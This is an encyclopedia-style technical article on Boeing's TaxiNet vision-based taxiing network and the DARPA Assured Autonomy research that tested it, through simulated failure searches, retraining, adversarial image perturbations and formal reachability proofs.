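# TaxiNet: Boeing's aircraft taxiing problem in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

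## The taxiing system and its safety requirements

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing built to guide an aircraft along the ground without a pilot. It uses a picture from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and the angle between its heading and that line. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft. Boeing supplied the system to research teams in Assured Autonomy, a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), so they could test their safety methods on a common problem. Other researchers have since used it as a benchmark.

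### The program and its taxiing problem

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy program on August 16, 2017. Its program manager, Neema (2017), laid out three phases in *Assured Autonomy*, lasting 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, gives the goal as "continual assurance", meaning that engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and updating that judgment while the system operates. The program focused on learning-enabled components, its term for parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training.

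Such components fit badly into the rules for aviation software. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, civil certification assumes that engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They trace code back to requirements, write tests from those requirements, and measure which code the tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may contain unintended functions.

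Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argued that neither tracing code to requirements nor measuring test coverage works for a trained network. A neural network's code is mostly a routine of multiplications and additions, much the same whether the network tracks runways or sorts photographs. Its behavior depends on numerical weights, and no engineer chose any of them to meet a requirement. A single test image can run nearly every line of the code, so full coverage is easy to achieve and rules out very few unexpected behaviors.

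DARPA also complained that existing standards assume a system stops learning once it is in service. This hardly applies to TaxiNet, which Boeing trained in advance. Neema did not expect testing alone to fill the gap either. His 2017 briefing quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

Neema's plan was for some teams to supply vehicles, simulators and unclassified "challenge problems", and for others to apply assurance tools to them. Boeing supplied the aircraft problem. The first phase was over by January 2020. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) named Boeing's partners as the University of California, Berkeley, the avionics company Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT. They had worked on centerline tracking and on obstacles in the aircraft's path, both in simulation and on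 a small test aircraft. Taxiing suited the first phase, for which Neema's illustrative target was a system with one or two low-complexity learned components. Cofer's slides give a harder problem for the second phase, which was to keep an aircraft clear of other air traffic.

Boeing's patent on a similar system, *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, explains why a company would want such a network. Autonomous aircraft locate themselves on the ground mainly by GPS, but even the best GPS has limited accuracy and can lose its signal because of weather or jamming.

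### Once round the loop

The camera is mounted on the right wing and faces forward. Boeing's network receives a colour image from the camera, 360 pixels wide and 200 high, and outputs two numbers.

Cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in metres. In Boeing's patent, CTE is positive to the right of the centerline and negative to the left, so an aircraft 1.2 m to the left has a CTE of −1.2. The patent measures from a point under the aircraft's center, whereas *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) measures from the nose wheel. Heading error (HE) is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the centerline.

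A conventional controller, written by hand and with no learned parts, turns both numbers into a steering angle. The aircraft rolls forward along a slightly different path, the camera takes its next picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats. This closed loop makes the system's safety harder to judge than the network's accuracy alone. One bad estimate may do no harm, because the next picture gives the controller a chance to correct the steering. But a run of errors in the same direction can carry the aircraft to positions and angles where the network has had little training and its estimates may get worse.

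Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* that the same CTE and HE can correspond to any number of camera images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera. Any proof about the closed loop has to account for all of these images in some way.

In most of this research, the loop runs inside X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. X-Plane draws the view from the wing and computes how the aircraft moves in response to steering. It also provides the aircraft's true position at every moment, so researchers can compare it with the network's estimate, and it lets them set the time of day, clouds and rain. The drawback is that the network receives only simulated images of runways.

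### The steering law, with numbers

A group at Stanford University fixed one setting that many later studies copied: a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, taxiing at 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State. (The literature says "taxiway" and "runway" almost interchangeably. This one is a runway.) Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the motion with two update rules, where p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle:

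p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, L the 5 m between front and back wheels, and Δt the time step. An aircraft that points away from the centerline drifts sideways, and steering changes where it points. The model leaves out tyre slip, wind and braking. The controller is a single line, with p in metres and both angles in degrees:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 5 m off the centerline and pointing 10° away from it gets a steering angle of −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −8.1°, which turns it back toward the line. Since v/L is 1 per second, the heading changes at tan 8.1° = 0.142 radians per second, or about 8° per second. Meanwhile, the aircraft is still moving outward at 5 × sin 10°, about 0.9 m/s. If the rules are applied in one-second steps, p grows to 5.9 m and then 6.0 m before it starts to shrink, so the aircraft needs about a metre of spare room even with perfect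 estimates.

Each metre of error in the network's estimate of p shifts the steering command by 0.74°, and each degree of error in θ shifts it by 0.44°. If the network estimates that the same aircraft is 2 m from the centerline instead of 5 m, the command is −5.9° and the aircraft turns back more slowly. If the estimate is 6 m on the opposite side, the p and θ terms cancel almost exactly, and the aircraft keeps moving away from the centerline at 0.9 m/s. If the error persists, the aircraft is 10 m from the centerline in under six seconds.

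Small errors also matter when they are steady. If every estimate of p is 2 m too low, the steering law will settle the aircraft parallel to the centerline but 2 m to one side, while the network's estimates place it exactly on the centerline. A steady error of 5° in the heading estimate will also settle the aircraft parallel to the centerline, but 3 m to one side.

Noise in the input image can be enough to make the system fail a safety test. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking networks by random sampling, uses this steering law and the same start of 5 m and 10°, but adds random noise to every pixel of the network's input. After 100 m of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 m of the centerline was below the required 90%.

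### Several networks, several limits

The name "TaxiNet" covers a family of networks, and a result for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Boeing's own network is convolutional, meaning that it scans an image for local patterns. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe 24 layers, five of them convolutional. On 11,108 images that Boeing shared, its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 m in CTE and 7.86° in HE. Asaadi and colleagues, working with an input of the same size, describe a network of about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights. The two teams may have had different versions or counted layers differently. Boeing also trained the network in Asaadi and colleagues' study several times, on images from different hours and weather, so the same architecture has several sets of weights.

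In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the Berkeley team of Fremont, Chiu and colleagues first tested a network from Boeing. Boeing initially withheld what images it had used for training, so that the team would not know in advance where the gaps were. Once Boeing had disclosed the training parameters, the team trained its own version and repeated the experiments. All the published figures come from these repeated experiments, so they describe Berkeley's copy and the retrained networks that followed. The team found the same overall pattern in Boeing's original.

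Stanford went the other way and made the network as small as it could. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, shrink each colour image to 8 rows of 16 grey pixels:

1. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. They resize what remains to 128 × 256 pixels and convert it to grayscale.
3. They divide it into 128 boxes of 16 × 16 pixels, and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
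4. They shift all the values so that the image averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging only the brightest pixels keeps the painted markings visible, where an ordinary average would blur them into the tarmac. Fixing the overall brightness helps the network cope with different light. The main benefit is that the input shrinks from 216,000 numbers to 128, which a network with only 32 ReLUs (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) can handle. Julian and colleagues wanted few ReLUs because the software that checks such networks runs faster on small ones, and they hoped a coarse image would also make it harder for small pixel changes to mislead the network. The smaller image seems to keep most of the information needed for steering. In 400 undisturbed simulations, the aircraft started up to 5 m from the centerline and up to 20° out of line with it, and was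 never much more than 1 m away after 20 seconds. Later work, including *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), calls this network "Tiny Taxinet", now usually written TinyTaxiNet.

Other groups have built their own networks for the taxiing task. In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), the researchers took a TaxiNet design from an industrial partner and trained it themselves on X-Plane images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses MobileNetV2, an image network unrelated to TaxiNet, in a simulated version of the task.

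The studies also differ in what they count as a failure.

| Network | Study | Requirement tested |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's, about 100 layers | Asaadi and colleagues | Less than 2 m from the centerline |
| Boeing's, 24 layers | Păsăreanu and colleagues | Within 8 m, and heading within 35° |
| Berkeley's copies | Fremont and colleagues | Within 1.5 m |
| TinyTaxiNet | Julian and colleagues | Within 10 m |
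| TinyTaxiNet | Katz and colleagues | Stays on the runway and moves toward its center |

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet is the 1.5 m limit, which in its strict form applies at every moment. A run that starts further out would fail at once, so Fremont and colleagues often used a weaker form, in which the aircraft may start up to 8 m from the centreline but must get within 1.5 m of it in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The 2 m limit is based on performance objectives that Boeing drew from professional pilots. Păsăreanu and colleagues also took their limits of 8 m and 35° from Boeing. The edge of the taxiway is at 8 m, and the aircraft becomes hard to manoeuvre beyond 35°.

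The tight limits of 1.5 m and 2 m are for checking how well the aircraft tracks the centerline, while the loose limits of 8 m and 10 m are for checking whether it stays on the pavement. An aircraft that taxis steadily 3 m to one side of the centerline fails the tight limits and passes the loose ones, so one study could report a failure and another a success on the same run.

DARPA funded several of these studies. Asaadi and colleagues worked under an Assured Autonomy contract, while Julian and colleagues had a DARPA contract and support from the National Science Foundation and NASA. Berkeley was one of the program's teams, and Collins led another that included Stanford. Păsăreanu and colleagues, who included a Boeing researcher, published their 2023 study after the program's planned end.

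More recent work uses taxiing as a ready-made test problem. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use it as one of four test cases for a method that blocks unsafe actions. TinyTaxiNet, joined to a network that generates runway images, is a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) treats taxiing as a benchmark that others have already verified. It uses taxiing only to measure how faithfully a model can imitate the camera, and applies its new safety analysis to an emergency-braking problem.

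## Finding failures in simulation and retraining the network

The most direct way to test TaxiNet against Boeing's 1.5 m requirement is to simulate many taxi runs under varied conditions and look for runs that fail. Engineers call this falsification, and call the conditions of a failed run a counterexample. Fremont and colleagues at Boeing, UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz used falsification to find failed runs, worked out why they failed, and then retrained the network to see whether the failures would go away.

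### A program that generates test conditions

They used VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) describe in *VERIFAI*. It searches through values of a few scene features that a person would recognise, and the simulator draws the matching image. For taxiing, the six features were the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance to the side, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. VerifAI does not search pixel by pixel because most settings of the 216,000 numbers in a TaxiNet image look like static, which no camera would produce.

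The team set the ranges in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program stands for a probability distribution over scenes, as *Scenic* (2020) defines it, so it can produce a different scene each time it runs. The line `ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ rd`, for example, places the aircraft at random between 8 m left and 8 m right of the centerline, at a distance `rd` down the runway. The whole program covered these conditions:

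- The time is anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm.
- Two runs in three are dry, with any of six cloud types. The others have a rain setting between 25% and 100%, and only clouds that can produce rain. (X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below about 25%.)
- The aircraft starts up to 8 m to either side of the centerline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30° out of line.

Fremont and colleagues chose these ranges so that a well-steered aircraft could always reach the centerline within ten seconds. No run could therefore fail just because its starting conditions made success impossible. They had also varied a tire mark on the runway, but dropped it because it had so little effect.

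### Scoring a run

VerifAI needs the requirement in a form that a computer can check against a recorded run. The team used metric temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ with the subscript [0,10] means "at some moment in the next ten seconds". With CTE as the distance from the centerline on either side, the strict requirement and the weaker one are:

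φ_always = □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

φ_eventually = ◇_[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

Under the second formula, an aircraft that reaches the line after six seconds and swings out to 3 m after twenty fails.

A bare pass or fail gives no sign of how close the run came to the other result, so VerifAI also computes a robustness value, ρ. It is positive when the aircraft meets the requirement with room to spare and negative when it breaks it. For the strict formula, Fremont and colleagues define ρ as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 m, with the sign reversed. Under the usual rules of the logic, the weaker formula gives the same quantity, measured only from the tenth second on:

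ρ = 1.5 − (greatest CTE from 10 s to 30 s)

ρ is 0.6 if the aircraft's worst deviation in that period is 0.9 m, and −2.5 if it is 4 m. Some of VerifAI's search methods use ρ as feedback to move toward conditions where the margin is smaller, even before they have found a failure.

### What went wrong in 4,000 runs

The team hardly needed such methods at first. In just over 4,000 random runs, Berkeley's copy of TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time. The aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs, or about one failure in five, and tracked poorly in the other failures.

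VerifAI stores the conditions and the robustness value ρ of every run in a table, and the team plotted ρ against each condition. Performance was similar along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where ρ dropped to around −30, meaning the aircraft was more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m. In the simulated images, the crossing hides both the centerline and the edge markings.

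Time of day mattered just as much. Nearly all late-morning runs passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed, which the team attributed to dim light. The effect of clouds was harder to explain, because the network did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am but much better under the clouds at 2 pm. Too much light could not explain the poor afternoon results, since the network did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

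When the team compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow affected performance, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, cleared the sky and varied only the time, running the series with and without X-Plane's shadows. Performance swung up and down through the afternoon only when the shadows were on. Because the two series differed only in the shadows, this is much stronger evidence of the shadow's effect than the pattern in the table.

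One more test separated the network from the controller. The team repeated the counterexamples with the simulator's true CTE and HE in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. The controller could handle all of these situations when it had correct information, so the failures came from the network's errors. (A different controller might have tolerated some of those errors, which this test does not address.)

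### Retraining with different images

For retraining, the team kept the number of images and the training settings the same as for the original network, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images. They first used the Scenic program from the failure search to generate a general set with one image from each scene. For a second version, they replaced random sampling with a Halton sequence, a fixed series of points that covers the ranges more evenly than random points do. A third set gave extra weight to the parts of the runway where the network did badly.

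| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| General, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| General, Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted to failures | 86% | 0.5% |

General images removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the Halton-trained network still handled the crossing badly. In the weighted set, the team raised the share of images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%. They also raised the share taken in the first 400 m from 20% to 35%, because the network had trouble there too.

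Because the total number of images was fixed, these increases left fewer images of the rest of the runway. The share from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 m fell from 40% to 10%, and the share from the last 400 m fell from 20% to 5%. The weighted network did worse than both general ones over the rest of the runway, and Fremont and colleagues suggest that further gains may need larger training sets. At the crossing, the weighted network rarely left the runway any more, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centerline. The drop in runway departures from 0.6% to 0.5% is only four runs in 4,000, too few to mean much.

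The team chose these weights by hand after looking at the plots, but VerifAI could find similar ones automatically. Its cross-entropy sampler gradually shifts the probabilities toward conditions that produce low scores. After about 1,200 runs with the network trained on random general images, the sampler put 79% of starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% in the first 200 m.

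The least successful approach was adding images to the general set. The team took the network that had scored 82% and trained it for 20 more passes through the data, with 20% more images. Additional general images raised its score to 85%. Images from the sampler's failure conditions left it at 82%, and images from around the crossing lowered it to 73%.

That drop likely occurred because the crossing hides the markings the network relies on elsewhere. Training on many such images pushes the network to use whatever other cues are visible there, and these may be useless or misleading on the rest of the runway.

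But the number of crossing images cannot fully explain the gap. By the probabilities in the Scenic programs, the stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 m supplied about a quarter of the training images both in this experiment and in the weighted set, whose network scored 86%. The team trained the weighted network on a new set and checked its progress against general images. In this experiment, they continued from a finished network and also added crossing images to the validation set (the images held back for checking progress), which could have hidden a decline on ordinary stretches. Each score also comes from a single trained network, so chance may account for part of the gap.

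Even the best version failed one run in seven. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. They had also done only one round of testing and retraining.

### Working backward from the runway's edge

Random runs find common failures quickly but take longer to find rare ones. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) looked for a faster way to find rare failures in a Stanford network that Katz and colleagues had described. They divided the possible positions and headings into a grid with 101 points in each of three dimensions, about a million in all. At each point they rendered one image and recorded the resulting steering command. Then they worked backward from the runway's edge, 10 m from the centerline,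 to find every starting point on the grid from which those commands would take the aircraft off the runway.

This took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every point. They also did the calculation with perfect position estimates, because an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outward will leave the runway no matter how well the network performs. The difference between the two results is due to the network's errors.

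One unexpectedly large group of failures began about 110 m down the runway, where the network mistook a marking at the side for the centerline and steered the aircraft toward it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch in the runway's color, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere, the aircraft did worse at night because the centerline was hard to see too.

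Random simulation took an average of 145 runs to produce the side-marking failure once. At that rate, a tester who made 100 random runs would have about an even chance of missing it.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended the method to five runways, three times of day and two cloud conditions. The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening images but had little effect on this network, though it had affected Berkeley's. Clouds also made little difference, which the researchers attribute to the averaging used to shrink each image before it reaches the network.

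They also tried retraining, and adding failure images to the original set worked better for them than it had for Berkeley. The set of starting conditions that led the aircraft off the runway shrank by 20%. This required balancing the failure images against the original ones so that the network would not lose what it had already learned. At a second airport, the retrained network still did worse than the original from some starting positions. Some runs there failed where another runway merged from the right, a layout missing from the added images.

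### Searching for the likeliest disturbances

These tests all change the scene or the aircraft's starting position, whereas Julian and colleagues, at Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center, changed the image itself. In 400 runs with unaltered images and four types of cloud, their TinyTaxiNet brought the aircraft to an average of 0.29 m from the centerline, with its heading always within 2°. But these runs all took place between 9 am and 3 pm, so they left out the early-morning light in which Berkeley's network had failed.

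Their method, adaptive stress testing, turns reinforcement learning around. Normally a program learns by trial and error to control a vehicle well. Here the program controls the disturbances, and it learns to make the vehicle fail in the most probable way. If the disturbance at step i has probability p(aᵢ), the program looks for the sequence with the largest product

p(a₀) × p(a₁) × … × p(aₜ₋₁)

that ends with the aircraft more than 10 m from the centerline. In practice it adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A run that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty, which is bigger the further the aircraft was from failing, so the program learns to cause failures first and to make them likelier afterwards.

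A disturbance to an 8 × 16 image consists of 128 numbers, and a new one is needed every second, which makes the search difficult. Julian and colleagues reduced each choice to one number, δ, the most that any pixel may change. They used Marabou, a network verification tool, to check whether any change within that limit could shift the steering command by at least a given amount. Marabou either finds such a change or proves that there is none. They repeated the check with different amounts, ten at a time, to find the largest possible shift. The learning program then only has to choose δ and whether to push left or right. Its probabilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, so small disturbances are more likely than large ones.

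The table gives results for the simplest version, in which every disturbance is full size and only its direction varies. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.028 is about 7 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

| Change allowed per pixel | Result | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No failure found | – |
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 s | −126 |
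| 0.035 | Failure after 21 s | −148 |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 s | −98 |

The most likely failure in this table came from eleven strong disturbances in a row, which were more probable than 26 weaker ones. With a limit of 0.040, the program could push the aircraft left until it ran off the taxiway. With a limit of 0.035, a constant push was too weak, so the program turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When six disturbances were available, the program made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centerline until it left the taxiway.

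Random noise did far less. At each step, the researchers tried 5,000 random disturbances of up to 0.035 and kept the one that changed the steering most, but the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centerline. Random changes to 128 pixels largely cancel out, while Marabou's all push the steering the same way. (The random noise in SAVER did cause failures, but there the limit was 1 m instead of 10 m.)

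In the images from the failed runs, the disturbances had darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge. They changed the steering most when the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues then replayed the disturbances from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes but otherwise stayed on the taxiway.

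### Realistic scenes and altered pixels

Fremont and colleagues argue that their counterexamples matter more than pixel-level ones because they could easily arise in the real world. Afternoon shadows appear at an airport every sunny day, and engineers can generate more images of them for retraining. Marabou calculates its disturbances from the network's own weights, and a sequence of 26 is unlikely to occur naturally.

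VerifAI can only find failures that involve features included in the Scenic program. A pixel search doesn't need those features specified in advance, and in this case it led to a physical weakness, the gap between dashes, that engineers can check with ordinary scenes. Julian and colleagues suggested testing skid marks and reflective puddles next. Berkeley's tire-mark test covers part of that suggestion, though for a different network.

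Neither kind of search can show that a system is safe. TinyTaxiNet might fail under disturbances smaller than 0.027. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) drove a simulated aircraft off the runway with changes of at most 0.021 per pixel. Like Julian and colleagues, they used a network that reads 8 × 16 images and a limit of 10 m, but their steering law was different and their controller received ten images a second instead of one. In Julian and colleagues' setup, a 200 m run lasts about 40 steps, and with two choices at each step there are about a trillion possible sequences. Their program tried only a small fraction of these, from a single starting point near the centerline.

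## Proving safety with a model in place of the camera

A safety proof, unlike a search for failures, has to cover every possible run, so it needs a mathematical description of each part of the loop. Such descriptions exist for the steering law and the aircraft's motion, but not for the camera. As Katz and colleagues point out, a proof about TinyTaxiNet would have to start by defining the set of all 8 × 16 images that look like a runway, and there is no known way to do that.

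Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with a surrogate, a simpler model that they can analyse. Katz and colleagues used a network that generates runway images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used a table of how often Boeing's network makes each kind of mistake. In both cases, the result applies to the aircraft only as far as the surrogate matches the behaviour of the real camera and network.

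### An image generator joined to the network

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. The images showed the runway from positions up to 11 m either side of the centerline and at headings up to 30° away from it. During training, the generator produces an image for a given position and heading, and a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Both networks improve by competing, which pushes the generator toward realistic images.

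The generator takes four numbers: the CTE, the HE, and two latent variables. The latent variables have no assigned meaning, but they let the generator make different images for the same position and heading. For example, one image might show a painted dash where another shows a gap.

The generator produces the kind of image that TinyTaxiNet reads, so the researchers could join the two end to end. The joined network takes four numbers as input and outputs the estimates that set the steering command. The researchers then only had to specify ranges for those four numbers instead of describing a set of 128-pixel images.

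Most network-checking software handles only simple layered networks with ReLUs, so the team trained a larger convolutional generator and then trained a small one, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy it. They also tried training the small generator directly against the second network. That version seemed to produce only images of the gaps between dashes, so they did not use it for the proof.

### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

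The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128, or 16,384, cells, each about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. They then worked out where the aircraft could go from each cell:

1. A verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering commands that the joined network can produce anywhere in the cell, for any values of the latent variables.
2. The motion rules turn these extremes into a range of next positions and headings. For example, the next position is at most p_max + v Δt sin θ_max.
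3. Every cell that overlaps this range counts as a possible next cell.

The resulting map contains every path the joined system can take. It also contains some impossible paths, because each step rounds outward to whole cells. If no path from a cell leads off the runway, an aircraft starting in that cell will stay on the runway. If some path does, the result is inconclusive, because rounding may have created that path.

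To find the safe cells, the team set F = 1 for every cell more than 10 m from the centerline. Every other cell c takes the highest value among its possible next cells c′:

F(c) = max F(c′)

Cells that end with F = 0 are safe. They include starting positions across the whole width of the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outward. Katz and colleagues think an aircraft there probably has no time to turn back, in which case better estimates would not help.

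A second calculation ran forward from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank for 16 seconds to a small region around the center with small heading errors. It then stopped changing, which means that an aircraft in that region can never leave it. But the starting set includes aircraft at the edge of the runway pointing outward, so the calculation does not show that every aircraft stays on the pavement on the way to that region.

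### Images the generator cannot make

Both guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Their recall measure is the share of training images within a chosen distance of some generated image. For the generator they used, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

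Recall is useful for comparing generators, but even when a generated image closely matches a real one, the proof does not cover the real image. In Julian and colleagues' stress tests, changes of 0.028 per pixel were enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. Across 128 pixels, that is a distance of at most 0.32. Those changes were chosen to do the most harm. A generator's errors are unlikely to be as harmful, but recall cannot rule that out.

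The measure also uses only the training images, which all come from one short stretch. The side marking in Chakraborty and Bansal's tests lies outside that stretch, so the failures at the marking do not contradict the proof. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

### Tighter proofs at a higher price

Outward rounding can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe, because it adds states the aircraft cannot reach. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced these extra states to two causes. First, the original method combines the most rightward command in a cell with the most rightward heading, although the steering law tends to give that command where the aircraft points furthest left. Second, the method rounds up to whole cells after every step, so the extra states accumulate.

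The one-step method keeps track of which steering command goes with which position and heading. The two-step method also follows the aircraft through two steps before rounding.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | Not given |
| One-step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Two-step | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

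The extra precision matters most in harder cases. When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained network, both new methods succeeded where the original failed. But the two-step analysis took the equivalent of 165 days on one machine, and it covers only images from the same generator. The convergence time also depends on the details of the calculation. The original method gave 22 seconds in Cai and colleagues' rerun, instead of 16.

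*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes the joined network as a benchmark called linearizenn, with 60 problems and a combined time limit of 15 hours. These problems cover only the network, not the aircraft's motion, so solving them does not prove that the aircraft taxis safely. But faster tools would help with the full proof, which has to solve a similar problem for every cell. The tool that Cai and colleagues used for taxiing, nnenum, placed 11th of 13 overall. A team including Bak placed second with vibecheck, which they built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

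### Better image models

Other researchers have tried to improve the generator. Latent variables are a problem for proofs because they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of values corresponds to real conditions. If the range is too wide, the proof must cover images that no camera would produce. Katz and colleagues had already cut their range from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the limits contained visible flaws.

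In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues removed the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. They also trained the generator so that the controller would respond to the generated image as it would to the real one. On four other control problems, including braking a car and balancing a pole, the computed range of safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator like Katz and colleagues'.

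Geng and colleagues did not test taxiing. At the same CTE and HE, an aircraft can be beside a painted dash or a gap, and a generator with one image per state cannot show both. In Julian and colleagues' tests, that difference decided whether the aircraft stayed on the taxiway.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* keeps the variation but aims to tie it to physical quantities. In its color braking problem, the latent variable is the height of the sun, so a proof can cover a stated range of lighting. On 1,002 taxiing test images, its generator had a pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' generator of almost the same size, whose training data included those images. The researchers set the latent variables to the middle of their range for this comparison, so it measures the accuracy of a typical image, not whether the generator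 can produce the full variety of real ones.

### A table in place of camera and network

All of these proofs depend on a network small enough to analyse. Boeing's own network is far larger, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both it and the camera with probabilities. They sorted positions into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and headings into three bands of about 23°: left, straight and right. Then they ran the network on Boeing's 11,108 images and counted how often it put each true band in each estimated band. The result is a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

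| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the probability that the network estimates it points left is 2,139 / 7,035, or 30.4%.

The researchers used these probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the table. A simplified controller steers left, right or straight ahead in response, and the aircraft moves to a new band. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all paths that take the aircraft more than 8 m from the centerline or more than 35° out of line with it. A 30-step analysis takes less than a tenth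 of a second, however large the network is.

A short path from the published model shows how the calculation works. The aircraft starts centered and straight, so it should go straight on. It turns right by mistake in two cases:

- The network places it correctly at the center but estimates that it points left: 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256.
- The network places it left of center and estimates that it points left or straight: 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010.

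The total is 0.266. In this model, one right turn moves the aircraft into the next band to the right, with its heading also to the right. The same two mistakes are now much less likely, with probabilities of 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036 and 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.0005, or 0.037 in total. A second right turn breaks the 35° limit, so the probability of this path is

0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The corresponding path with two mistaken left turns has a probability below one in 100,000, mainly because the network never estimated that a left-pointing aircraft pointed right. The aircraft can also leave the taxiway in three steps, by turning right once and then going straight twice, and this too has a probability of about 0.9%.

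These percentages are more useful for comparing two versions of the system than for deciding whether either is safe enough. They are not failure rates for the real system, because a single turn in the model moves the aircraft by a whole band in both position and heading, while the real controller makes small adjustments.

### Discarding suspect images

Păsăreanu and colleagues made one such comparison by adding an internal check on the network. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns of activity inside the network that occurred only when its estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5°. One of these patterns appeared for 755 images. In the modified system, an image that triggers one of the selected patterns does not reach the controller. The camera takes another picture, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row.

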